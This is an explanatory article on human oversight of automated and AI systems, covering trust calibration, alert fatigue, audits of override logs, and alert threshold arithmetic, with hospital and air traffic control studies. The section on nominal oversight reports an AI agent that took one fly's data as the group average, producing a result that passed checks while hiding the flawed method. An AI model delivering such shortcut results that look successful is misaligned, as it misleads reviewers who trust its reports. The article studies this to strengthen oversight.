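# Designing AI systems for people who have learned to ignore automation: trust, transparency and human oversight

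## What it means for people to ignore automation

In human-machine teaming, a person and an automated system share a task, and the result depends on both. A hospital's prescribing software checks orders while a doctor writes them. An alarm panel tracks pressures and temperatures while an operator runs the plant. Other systems scan network traffic or code and pass on whatever looks wrong to security staff or software developers. Much of what these systems produce is alerts, also called alarms, warnings or flags, which are meant to make a person notice or do something. In many such workplaces, staff dismiss most alerts, and anyone who installs a new AI system there has to account for the habits people formed with the old one.

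*Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a study of military AI from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes human-machine teaming as a relationship shaped by factors related to the human, the machine and the interaction between them. The word "team" can give the machine too much credit, but the emphasis on interaction is useful to an engineer because an accurate detector and a competent nurse can still work badly together.

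### What the person is there to do

A person working with an automated system can have different roles. Sometimes the person decides and the machine advises, as when a radiologist reads a scan with a suggested finding beside it. Sometimes the person approves or rejects an action the machine has already chosen, as when an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out work in several steps, asks whether it may delete a file. In other cases, the person monitors a machine that acts by itself and steps in if needed, as a ship's officer does with an automatic navigation system.

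The effect of ignoring automation depends on what the system does. If a doctor ignores a system's advice, she is left with her own decision. A permission prompt holds up work until someone answers it, so inattentive people usually click yes rather than leave it unanswered. If the officer on watch stops monitoring a ship that is steering itself, the ship carries on. The same inattention can therefore be recorded as a rejection of advice or as consent to a prompt, and it may not be recorded at all when the system runs by itself.

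### Trust, reliability and calibration

Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review of research on trust in people and machines, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the person faces uncertainty and has something to lose. The agent can be a machine or another person.

Lee and See define trust as an attitude to distinguish it from reliance, which is behaviour. In their account, beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a system and still not use it, because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect whether trust leads to reliance. Trust is therefore hard to infer from a usage log, because the log records behaviour and trust is only one possible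 cause of that behaviour.

Reliability, by contrast, is a property of the machine. It is how consistently the machine does what it should. Lee and See place it under performance, one of three kinds of information on which people base their trust. The other two are process (how the automation works, and whether its methods suit the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it, and whether people are using it for that). Trust that rests on only one of these can be fragile. For example, a nurse who knows only a monitor's track record has little other reason to trust it after it performs badly for a week.

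Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. University of Michigan's *Supporting Trust Calibration and Attention Management in Human-Machine Teams* (2019) describes how overtrust leaves a machine running too long without human intervention, while undertrust leads operators to supervise it at the expense of their other tasks.

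Lee and See also describe trust by its resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much trust changes with a system's capability; at low resolution, a large difference in capability barely changes how much people trust the system. Specificity concerns whether trust applies to a single function or the whole system, and to the present moment or the long run. If a prescribing system checks allergies very well and drug interactions badly, staff who trust the whole system moderately may look well calibrated on average while trusting the allergy checks too little and the interaction checks too much.

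### Use, misuse and disuse

The standard terms for what people do with automation come from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. They define use as an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead people to monitor poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse. The fourth term, abuse, applies when designers automate a function or managers install it without due regard for the effect on human performance.

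Lee and See give examples of both too much and too little reliance on automation. The cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. This is misuse, and it overlaps with what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output without enough checking. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers and undermined their potential benefits.

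The term "disuse" applies only when people ignore automation that would have helped. Many alerts need no action, because they are false or because they report something true that the reader already knows or that does not matter. These are nuisance alerts, and a nurse loses nothing by silencing one. An override, meaning any decision to dismiss an alert or depart from a recommendation, can therefore be either disuse or good judgement.

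Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse. They trace these alarms to designers who set the trade-off between false alarms and missed events without considering the base rate, which is how often the event occurs. They also hold that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. On this view, a search for the fault often should not start with the operator.

### Acting on alerts and relying on silence

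A warning system gives people information both when it sounds and when it stays quiet. Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguished compliance from reliance. Compliance is acting on an alert, as when someone checks the stove because the smoke alarm sounded. Reliance is taking the absence of an alert as evidence that nothing is wrong, as when a driver changes lanes without looking over their shoulder because the blind-spot light is dark. Lee and See use "reliance" for depending on automation in general, so "reliance on silence" is a less ambiguous name for Meyer's second response.

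Meyer's earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), had already suggested the distinction. It also found that people did not make the best use of the warning system's information, whether or not it was valid.

How readily a person should comply with alerts depends on the share that are true, known as the positive predictive value, while how far they should rely on silence depends on how often the system misses something. The two responses aren't fully separate, since a run of false alerts can also make people doubt the silences. But a person can rely on silence without complying with alerts. A nurse may dismiss every alert from a bedside monitor and yet skip a check on the patient because the monitor has been quiet. She might well say she doesn't trust the monitor, even though she relies on it to decide when to check patients.

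### Dismissing everything and approving everything

Dismissing every warning and approving every recommendation can be the same behaviour, even though the first appears to show too little trust and the second too much. In both cases the person has found the response that clears the screen and gives it without reading, so a script that pressed the same key would produce the same outcomes. This can be described as low resolution, in Lee and See's sense, because the quality of the output varies from case to case and the person's response does not vary with it.

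The same person may accept one output from a system and dismiss another, and the simplest reason is effort. For example, a doctor's prescribing software might fill in a recommended dose and then warn of a drug interaction. She can accept the dose and dismiss the warning with one click each, but changing the dose means typing a new figure, and heeding the warning means starting the order again. If she takes the easier option both times, the log records an acceptance and an override a few seconds apart, even though her trust in the system may not have changed.

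Paperwork can also discourage people from overriding a system. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), an analysis that combines psychology, law, philosophy and computer science, suggests that people who must file a report after each override may let an output stand if they doubt they could justify changing it.

Another explanation is that the doctor has learned from experience, perhaps after months of correct doses and mistaken warnings. Sterz and colleagues describe "learned carelessness", a term from earlier psychological work: when a system performs well, it is rational for people to turn their attention elsewhere, and if nothing bad happens for some time, they stop checking. Something similar plausibly happens with warnings, as each one that a doctor dismisses without consequence makes the next easier to dismiss. The resulting fall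 in response is known as alert fatigue.

More charitably, the doctor may have judged, correctly, that the dose function is good and the warning function is bad, which Lee and See would count as high functional specificity. Her clicks would look the same for weeks either way. The difference appears only in the unusual case when the dose is wrong or the warning is true, and then it matters a great deal whether she was still reading.

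### When oversight is only nominal

Oversight is nominal when a formal review exists but would not stop a wrong output. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer from the research institute Data & Society, apply the word to a pause button, approval prompt or progress report that looks like supervision but lacks the conditions needed to act on it. For oversight to be real, the reviewer needs at least information, time, competence and the authority to change the outcome. Passi and Singh similarly advise organisations that deploy AI agents to assign oversight only together with time, training, authority and expertise in the subject.

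During fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, researchers asked an AI agent to compare the movement of fruit flies with a light on and with it off. The agent should have computed averages for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. By chance, that fly's speeds were close to the group mean, so the final figures fell within the permitted tolerance and the task counted as a success. The researchers found the fault only when they reviewed the agent's steps. Even a diligent reviewer would have approved the result if they had seen only the output file.

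More information takes longer to review, though. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Checking how the agents reached the answer meant reading a log of 7,230 words. A reviewer who had to approve fifty such answers in one morning would have all the information but no time to use it. Sterz and colleagues add that extreme time pressure can also leave people unable to act, if they have only a split second to override an output.

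Competent reviewers understand both the subject and the machine. A physician with long experience of a disease is better able to notice a wrong diagnosis, but she also needs a realistic idea of where the system tends to fail. On authority, Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to influence the system, such as a stop button that does not work. Another example is a workplace that by default disregards what the reviewer does.

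Sterz and colleagues would not consider information, time, competence and authority sufficient for human oversight. Their own conditions are causal power, epistemic access (knowing enough about the situation to act well), self-control and fitting intentions. Information roughly corresponds to epistemic access and authority to causal power, while time and competence support them. The other two conditions, self-control and fitting intentions, are additions. Monitoring a fleet of autonomous vehicles may be so dull that any normal person's mind wanders. A hiring manager who must guard against unfairness may also have orders to invite only the best candidates, and the two duties can conflict. Either person could meet the first four conditions and still let a bad output through.

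The objection is sound. A missing condition is strong evidence that the oversight is nominal, but meeting all four does not prove that it works, which only a test can show. The conditions are still useful because an employer can check them before anyone starts the job, whatever definition of oversight the law may add.

According to Sterz and colleagues, a person is morally responsible for reducing a risk only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. A reviewer who could not see the error, or could not have changed the result, does not meet these conditions. Passi and Singh apply the existing term "moral crumple zones" to people in this position, who are better placed to absorb blame than to prevent harm.

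### A log with 95 percent overrides

Suppose a prescribing system raises 1,000 alerts on a hospital ward in one month. Doctors change the order after 50 of them and override the other 950, an override rate of 95 percent. A manager may conclude that the doctors are careless, while the doctors may answer that the alerts are useless. We can't determine who is right from the override rate alone, as three imaginary wards with these same figures illustrate.

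| Ward | Alerts that needed action | Necessary changes | Needless changes | Justified overrides | Mistaken overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 40 | 40 | 10 | 950 | 0 |
| South | 300 | 50 | 0 | 700 | 250 |
| East | 40 | 2 | 48 | 912 | 38 |

The doctors on North ward read every alert and miss none that matter, but the system wastes their time. On South ward, three in ten alerts needed action, and the doctors dismissed five out of six of those. On East ward, the manager and the doctors are both right, because the alerts are as poor as North's and the doctors respond without reading them. They change one order in twenty, more or less at random, and so catch 2 of the 40 alerts that mattered.

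Telling the wards apart requires knowing whether each alert needed action, which the log does not record. Response times help a little, but an experienced doctor can recognise in one second an alert she already considered for the same patient that morning. A doctor may also respond sensibly to a warning by keeping the drug and ordering a blood test to watch for the interaction, and this still counts as one of the 950 overrides.

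Calling even the doctors on East ward careless would be hasty. If they had a few seconds for each alert and could not see the patient's laboratory results, they lacked two of the conditions for real oversight. People's general attitudes to automation also don't reliably show who will check it poorly. Lee and See report an experiment in which, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4 percent of its failures, while the others detected 18.7 percent. They call the result unexpected, and a single experiment is limited evidence, but it is a reason not to judge how careful staff are by asking how they feel about machines.

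A log of approvals also doesn't show whether anyone read the recommendations. If the doctors accept 95 percent of the recommended doses, the recommendations may be excellent, or the doctors may be accepting them without reading them.

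## Finding out why people ignore the current system

An audit can come close to showing whether a ward's staff override alerts because they are careless or because the alerts are useless, which an override log alone can't show. Before adding AI to a workplace, engineers should count the alerts each person receives per shift, time the responses, ask experts to judge a sample of overrides, and then watch and interview the staff. The results show which faults the new system would inherit and give engineers the baseline they need to judge later whether it improved anything.

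### Counting alerts and timing responses

Alerts should be counted per person and per shift, because a department's total doesn't show how unevenly they fall. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 patients in a children's hospital. Each session lasted up to six hours and had between 10 and 1,430 alerts, with a median of 75. One child in intensive care accounted for more than a quarter of all 5,070 alerts, so hardly any shifts would have been close to the average.

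The count should cover every source, including any approval requests from AI agents, because they all draw on the same person's attention. In *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*, a hospital team first stood in the unit for 10 hours and tallied the audible alerts. The vital-signs monitors produced 564 of the 751, and ventilators, beds and infusion pumps produced most of the others. The team then downloaded the monitors' log and found one specific kind of alert to work on. Oxygen alerts were the most frequent type, 94 percent of them had the lower of two priorities, and two-thirds of those lower-priority alerts ended without anyone silencing them.

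Measuring response times requires defining what counts as a response. Bonafide and colleagues measured the time from the start of the alert until the nurse entered the room or looked in through a window or door. They timed only alerts that sounded when no clinician was in the room, since a nurse already at the bedside can't respond in this sense.

Auditors should report the slowest responses as well as the median. On the general ward, nurses responded to 90 percent of alerts within 25 minutes when the patient's equipment had produced fewer than 30 nuisance alerts in the previous two hours, but within 64 minutes when it had produced 80 or more. The median response time fell from 9.8 minutes to 8.3, so reporting it alone would make nurses seem slightly quicker under heavy alerting.

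### Judging whether overrides were justified

Experts should judge a separate random sample of overrides for each type of alert. A sample of 100 is large enough to tell a good alert from a bad one. If experts find 90 of the 100 overrides justified, the true share probably lies between about 83 and 94 percent. They should also review some alerts that staff acted on, to find needless changes, and some cases with no alert, to find events the system missed.

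At least two experts should judge each case against written criteria, preferably without knowing what the staff member did. They should decide separately whether the alert was correct and whether it called for action. In the intensive care unit that Bonafide and colleagues filmed, 95 percent of heart-rate alerts were correct, yet only 1 percent needed action. On the ward, 24 percent of oxygen alerts were correct and 2 percent needed action. Nurses could reasonably ignore most alerts of both kinds, but a better sensor would prevent few of the heart-rate alerts, because most of them were already correct.

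This work can be done on a large scale. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014), nurse scientists annotated 12,671 heart-rhythm alerts from intensive care and reached 95 percent agreement. In the children's hospital, research assistants first assessed 4,674 alerts and a physician checked every one, with only 54 needing a further opinion.

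Prescribing alerts are harder to judge, because a doctor may override one for good reasons that are not in the record. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which clinicians overrode 46 to 96 percent of alerts and experts considered 29 to 100 percent of the overrides appropriate. The appropriate share was at least 63 percent for allergy alerts, but ranged from 0 to 95 percent for drug interaction alerts.

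Two of the reviewed studies show why the override rate misleads. In one, clinicians overrode 93 percent of dose alerts, and experts judged 89 percent of those overrides appropriate. In the other, clinicians overrode 78 percent of alerts about doses for patients with poor kidney function, and experts judged only 29 percent of those overrides appropriate. Clinicians overrode the kidney alerts less often, but they wrongly dismissed about 55 of every 100, compared with about 10 of every 100 dose alerts.

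Part of the variation comes from the experts, since each research team wrote its own criteria. Agreement within a study was high, so two reviewers who share a standard will usually reach the same verdict, but reviewers at another hospital might reach a different one. The reasons clinicians enter also need checking. "Will monitor" was one of the most common, and it justifies an override only if someone then does the monitoring. An auditor can check this by looking for the follow-up blood test.

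There is less evidence about harm. According to Poly and colleagues, only five of the 23 studies examined adverse drug events, and all five reported an increase linked to inappropriate overrides. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) found only one study of outcomes for allergy alerts, in which overridden alerts seldom led to an adverse event. An audit that follows patients after an override would provide outcome data that most of this literature lacks.

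### Watching and interviewing staff

Logs do not record some causes. The monitors in the neonatal unit recorded that an oxygen alert had ended by itself, but not whether a nurse had first repositioned the baby or turned up the oxygen. The same entry could therefore describe a nuisance alert or a successful response.

Watching people at work fills part of this gap. For *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit*, observers shadowed nurses for two hours at a time and asked them to think aloud as alerts sounded. When nurses chose not to respond to an alert from outside the room, they most often said that it had been brief or that they were reassured because a parent was in the room and would call for help, a colleague was with the patient, or they had just checked the child. Nurses who gave these reasons were paying attention, though their judgment may have been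 wrong in some cases.

An observer also sees what staff receive when an alert goes off. On the ward that Bonafide and colleagues studied, most clinical alerts sent a text message to the nurse's phone with only the room number and the word "monitor". A nurse in another room could not tell from this whether the cause was a loose sensor or a failing heart, so advice to prioritise serious alerts would have been useless to her.

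Interviews work best when they cover particular alerts from a recent shift. Asking "What would you have had to do to act on this one?" may reveal that the nurse needed a doctor's order to change the alert limits, or that nobody could leave the other patients, while "Do you trust the system?" invites a general opinion. Managers should keep the answers out of performance reviews, or staff will say what they think managers want to hear. Even then, being watched can change how people behave. Four of the 36 filmed nurses said they had responded faster because of the cameras.

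### Separating overload, repeats and habituation

People are overloaded when they receive more alerts than they have time or attention to sort. They are habituated when they respond less to an alert because they have seen it many times, even if it is still as useful as before. An organisation that mistakes overload for habituation may redesign its alerts when it should be removing them.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested both explanations on the records of 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, these 93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners received about 1.27 million reminders, for example to offer a vaccine or order a diabetes test, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. In a typical full year, a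 clinician received over 4,000 reminders and accepted about a fifth of them. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1 percent of the drug alerts.

The likelihood that a clinician accepted a given reminder fell by 30 percent, in relative terms, for each additional reminder per patient visit. If clinicians who receive three reminders per visit accept 20 percent of them, the model predicts that those who receive four will accept about 14 percent and those who receive five about 10 percent.

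Ancker and colleagues also measured the separate effect of repeats, which they defined as alerts that reached the same clinician about the same patient within the same year. Repeats made up 26 percent of a typical clinician's reminders and 32 percent of the drug alerts. (The paper's abstract swaps these two figures.) Acceptance of reminders fell by 10 percent for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats.

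Clinicians tended to repeat their first decision about a drug alert. Those who overrode an alert the first time overrode its repeats 99.9 percent of the time. Among those who accepted the first one, the figure was 58 percent.

The number of patients or visits per year made no difference to acceptance. This is weak evidence that being busy has no effect, because an annual total does not capture how rushed a particular appointment was, and the researchers did not measure time pressure or interruptions. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit were more likely to accept reminders, which does not fit the overload explanation. Ancker and colleagues suspect this result reflects some unmeasured difference between patients.

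To look for habituation, Ancker and colleagues followed newly introduced reminders from the first month. Acceptance did not generally decline. It peaked early and then fell for only one reminder, which was for flu vaccination, and patients who came later in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. But only six new reminders met the study's criteria, and clinicians who already saw thousands of reminders a year may have had little enthusiasm for new ones from the start. Ancker and colleagues also cite an earlier study of alerts that asked doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial, in which the response rate fell from about 50 percent to 35 percent over 36 weeks. Habituation remains possible, and controlled experiments are a better way to detect it than old records.

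The 30 percent figure comes from comparing clinicians with one another, and those who receive more reminders also see different kinds of patients. Removing one reminder per visit might therefore have a smaller effect, or none.

Comparing override rates before and after a change can mislead. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where the pharmacists' override rate fell from 93 to 86 percent after it retired irrelevant alerts. Suppose pharmacists had overridden 930 of 1,000 alerts, and the hospital then removed 500 that they always overrode. They would now override 430 of the remaining 500, or 86 percent, without having changed their behaviour. A better measure is the share of alerts needing action that people act on, before and after the change.

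### What video of nurses can and cannot establish

In their 2015 film study, Bonafide and colleagues tested whether nuisance alerts slow people down. For each alert that might have been critical, they counted the nuisance alerts from the same patient over the previous two hours. In intensive care, nurses' median response time was 1.6 minutes after fewer than 30 nuisance alerts, 6.3 minutes after 30 to 79, and 16 minutes after 80 or more. The last figure is based on only 27 alerts.

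Alert fatigue would be expected to produce that pattern, but other explanations fit too. When a child's monitor sounds constantly, the nurse may have just examined the child and know that the child is stable, or the nurse may have been busy with another patient. Bonafide and colleagues acknowledge that their study was too small to adjust for such differences.

A larger study from the same research group did adjust for them, and the number of nuisance alerts in the previous two hours no longer affected response time. The researchers filmed 38 nurses and 100 children on a medical unit for 551 hours. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), a medical news report, the monitors produced 11,745 alerts, of which 50 needed action. The adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes.

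Nurses' response times varied with other factors. Nurses with a single patient responded in 3.5 minutes, compared with 10.6 minutes for those with more than two. When the alert signalled a lethal heart rhythm, nurses responded in 1.2 minutes. They took 5.5 minutes if the patient had already had an alert that needed intervention, and 10.7 minutes if not. They also responded faster when no family member was in the room. Nurses in their first year responded in 4.4 minutes and more experienced nurses in 8.8.

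The larger study deserves more weight on recent exposure, although it did not include intensive care, where the earlier study found the strongest effect. It is weaker evidence of what nurses learn over years. Almost every alert on this unit was a nuisance, so every nurse had good reason to expect the next one to be a nuisance too, whatever had happened in the last two hours. The slower responses of experienced nurses could reflect such learning, better judgement, or more demands from colleagues.

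Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's own summary, *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, reports an average response time of under a minute for alerts that needed action. The researchers take this as a sign that nurses were highly skilled at predicting which alerts mattered. They may have been, but the average covers at most 50 alerts, and the definition of "needing action" may have lowered it. In the 2015 study, an alert counted as needing action if it led to an intervention or if reviewers thought it should have. When a nurse arrives late and the child has already recovered, reviewers could easily class the alert as a nuisance, which would exclude the slow response from the average. If the later study used the same definition, its average would make nurses look somewhat faster than they were.

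### Controllers who act before the alert

In one study, air traffic controllers did not show a "cry wolf" effect, in which frequent false alerts lead people to miss true ones or respond to them later. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts, which warn that two aircraft are about to come too close together, at five facilities. Of these alerts, 47 percent were false, but controllers at the facilities with the most false alerts did not miss more true ones or respond to them later.

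The journal version of this research, *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), covers 495 alerts. Centres with more false alerts had more alerts without a response, but there was no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true, so controllers seem to have been ignoring false alerts.

They could do so because they were already watching the traffic, and they often changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, found the same habit in recordings from 22 US air traffic control facilities run by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). When controllers responded to a potential conflict, they acted before the alert 67 percent of the time. In the centres that handle aircraft between airports, controllers did not respond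 to 62 percent of conflict alerts, yet none of those cases led to an operational error.

An audit should establish what people know without the alert. A controller sees the aircraft on the radar screen whether or not an alert sounds, while the nurse in the corridor has only a room number, the word "monitor" and what she remembers about the child. A high override rate may do little harm when people can see the situation for themselves, but they have to guess when the alert is their only source.

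When the paths of two aircraft were hard to visualise, controllers relied more on the alerting system but complied less with its alerts. A good alert would help most in these cases, because an independent view of the traffic is least useful there.

The FAA data also show that a count of nuisance alerts depends heavily on its definition. Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that 81 to 87 percent of conflict alerts were nuisances. A year later, in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008), the same researchers called 62 percent unnecessary in the centres between airports and 44 percent in facilities near airports. These are the shares of alerts that received no response. In the centres, 67 percent of the remaining alerts came after a controller had already acted, and adding them brings the total to about 87 percent. Auditors need to decide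 before they begin whether to count such late alerts as nuisances, or two honest counts of the same system may differ by more than 30 points.

Wickens and colleagues found no cry-wolf effect, but only about 260 of the alerts they examined were true, too few to reveal a failure that occurs once in several thousand. Accident investigators see those rare failures. In 2006 the US National Transportation Safety Board expressed "serious concern" about the effectiveness of air traffic control alerts after studying 11 accidents, according to AIN's *NTSB* (2006), an aviation news item. Eleven accidents cannot establish how often controllers miss an alert, but they are a reason not to treat the radar study as proof that controllers respond reliably.

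The result may not extend to much worse systems either. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024) reports an expert review of 315 conflict alerts from a system in West Africa, 313 of which were false. Of 26 controllers surveyed, 19 reported a higher workload and 10 reported being less aware of the traffic situation. These are opinions rather than measured errors, but controllers who can tell real alerts from false ones when half are false may stop trying when nearly all are false.

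### Matching causes to remedies

Most workplaces will have several causes at once, often a different one for each type of alert.

| Cause | Sign in the data | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts | Experts find that the reported condition did not exist | Repair sensors, correct records, or fix the detection rule |
| True but needless alerts | The alert is correct, but experts see no need for action, or staff had already acted | Narrow the rule, adjust the threshold, or withhold the alert once someone has acted |
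| Repeats | The same person gets the same alert about the same case and gives the same answer | Store the first decision and alert again only if the facts change |
| Overload | Responses worsen when alerts arrive together, even for alerts that need action | Remove or combine low-value alerts and spread the rest among more people |
| Habituation | Responses to one type of alert decline over weeks, although its quality and the workload stay the same | Retire the alert if it has little value, or change how it looks or sounds |
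| No time or authority | Staff agree with the alert in interviews but could not leave other work or change the outcome | Add staff time, give the recipient authority, or send the alert to someone who has it |

False alerts often begin in the records. Légat and colleagues describe allergy lists that include ordinary side effects, and rules that warn about a whole class of drugs when the patient reacted to only one. Correcting the list once may not be enough. In one group of patients whose records listed a penicillin intolerance despite a negative skin test, staff recorded the allergy again without proper grounds for 20 of the 55 who returned to the medical centre within a year. Even a good AI model will raise the same false alerts if it reads those records.

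Storing the first decision has its own risk, since that decision may have been wrong. The system should therefore alert again after a relevant change, such as a higher dose or a new laboratory result. Because audit data are observational, the organisation should also try each remedy separately in a few departments first and compare those departments with the others, to learn which remedies help.

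### When the organisation switches the alarm off

Staff who can't turn off a nuisance alert ignore it, but a manager or technician can often disable it for everyone. Auditors should list every alert that someone has muted, disabled or reduced to a light on a panel, because counts of overrides don't include them. The list should give the date of each change, the reason for it and the person responsible.

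On 6 August 1997, Korean Air Flight 801 hit a hill on its approach to Guam, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The airport's radar system had a minimum safe altitude warning, which tells a controller that an aircraft is too low. The National Transportation Safety Board found in its 2000 accident report that the FAA had deliberately inhibited this warning to stop nuisance alerts. The system's coverage extended 55 nautical miles, but the FAA had suppressed warnings within 54, leaving them active only in a ring one mile wide. With the original settings, the controller would have received a warning about a minute before impact. The board named the captain's poorly executed approach as the main cause, and listed the inhibition and the FAA's failure to manage the system adequately as contributing factors.

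The drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in April 2010, killing 11 people. Its fire and gas detectors could trigger a general alarm throughout the rig, but the crew had set the system to alert only the bridge, where someone had to sound the general alarm by hand. Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, told the joint investigation by the US Coast Guard and the offshore drilling regulator that managers did not want false alarms to wake people at three in the morning. Transocean, the rig's owner, replied that the setting was intentional and followed accepted maritime practice.

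Transocean had a point, because a person who checks before waking 126 people can prevent the false alarms that lead a crew to ignore warnings. But the arrangement relied on a few people on the bridge to warn the whole rig, and they might have to interpret many gas alerts within minutes. That night they did not sound the general alarm until after an explosion.

People will keep finding reasons to silence alerts, some of them good. Allendoerfer and colleagues recommend a suppression function, similar to a snooze button, that lets the controller silence an alert but brings it back automatically when the situation meets further criteria.

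## Setting how often the system alerts

Most automated detectors compute a score for each case and alert when the score passes a threshold. A model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, may score every patient in a hospital every 15 minutes. If the hospital lowers the threshold, the model identifies more of the patients who will develop sepsis but also alerts staff about more patients who won't. The threshold affects how many alerts staff receive and how many of those are correct, and staff learn from this experience how to respond to later alerts.

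### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory sorts an alert system's outcomes into four kinds. A hit is an alert for a real event, and a miss is a real event with no alert. A false alarm is an alert when there is no real event, and a correct rejection is no alert when nothing is wrong. Sensitivity is the share of real events that produce an alert. Specificity is the share of non-events that produce no alert.

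Patients who will develop sepsis tend to score higher than the rest, but the two groups' scores overlap, so no threshold fully separates them. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires a detector whose scores for the two groups overlap less.

Psychologists measure the gap between the groups in standard deviations and call it d′ or, confusingly, sensitivity. Medical researchers more often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss would have an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector would have an AUROC of 1. Neither measure depends on the threshold, so a hospital can't use either to work out how many alerts to expect.

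Wickens and Colcombe (2007) write in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* that designers typically set the alert threshold low because they assume a miss is worse than a false alarm. That reasoning may be enough for a detector that acts by itself, such as a circuit breaker, but an alert only helps if someone responds to it.

### Why rare events make most alerts false

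Positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are true, follows from sensitivity, specificity and the base rate:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The top line is the true alerts, as a share of all cases. The bottom line adds the false ones.

Suppose a system checks 10,000 cases, of which 2 percent, or 200, are real events. With a sensitivity of 80 percent, it alerts on 160 of them. With a specificity of 90 percent, it also gives false alerts on 980 of the 9,800 other cases. Staff receive 1,140 alerts, of which 14 percent are true. False alerts outnumber true ones even at 90 percent specificity because there are 49 non-events for every event.

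If the engineers choose a stricter threshold, with a sensitivity of 60 percent and a specificity of 98 percent, the system finds 120 events and raises 196 false alerts. That makes 316 alerts, with a PPV of 38 percent.

PPV depends as much on the base rate as on the detector. At the looser setting, the same system would have a PPV of 67 percent in a unit where one case in five was a real event, but 1.6 percent where one in 500 was. A PPV that a vendor measured in intensive care is therefore a poor guide to the PPV on a general ward, even if the system's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both.

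### Counting the events that people catch

The system detects 40 more events at the looser threshold, but whether patients benefit depends on how staff respond. In this example, staff act on 30 percent of alerts at the looser setting and 70 percent at the stricter one, because they have learned that alerts at the stricter setting are more often true.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
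| True alerts | 160 | 120 |
| False alerts | 980 | 196 |
| PPV | 14% | 38% |
| Share of alerts acted on (assumed) | 30% | 70% |
| Events caught | 48 | 84 |
| Wasted checks | 294 | 137 |

The stricter system detects fewer events, yet staff catch 84 instead of 48. In general:

Events caught = cases × base rate × sensitivity × probability of response

The workplace determines the first two terms, so the quantity to maximise is sensitivity times the probability of response. This is 0.24 at the looser setting (0.8 × 0.3) and 0.42 at the stricter one (0.6 × 0.7). The stricter setting is better as long as its response rate is above 40 percent, because raising the response rate by a third, from 30 to 40 percent, makes up for losing a quarter of the sensitivity.

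Strictly, the relevant probability is that of responding to a true alert. The example assumes that staff can't tell true alerts from false ones and so respond to the same share of each. The studies of conflict alerts suggested that air traffic controllers with a radar screen in front of them largely could tell. A looser threshold does less damage when people can do this, because they ignore the false alerts and still respond to the true ones.

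Costs complicate the choice. A fuller version of the calculation is:

Total cost = (events not caught × cost of a miss) + (false alerts acted on × cost of a wasted check)

At the assumed response rates, the stricter threshold is better because it leaves fewer events uncaught (116 against 152) and wastes fewer checks. If a dedicated team checks every alert instead, the looser threshold misses 40 events and wastes 980 checks, while the stricter one misses 80 and wastes 196. The looser threshold therefore catches 40 more events but adds 784 wasted checks, or about 20 for each extra event caught. The team should use it if missing an event is worse than making 20 wasted checks, which is plausible for a deadly disease. The best threshold for the same detector can therefore differ between a dedicated response team and busy ward nurses.

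The comparison should also include the time staff spend reading alerts, even those they dismiss. At 30 seconds each, alerts would take nine and a half hours to read at the looser setting and about two and a half at the stricter one. Events that staff would have noticed anyway shouldn't count as catches for the system.

### Whether response follows accuracy

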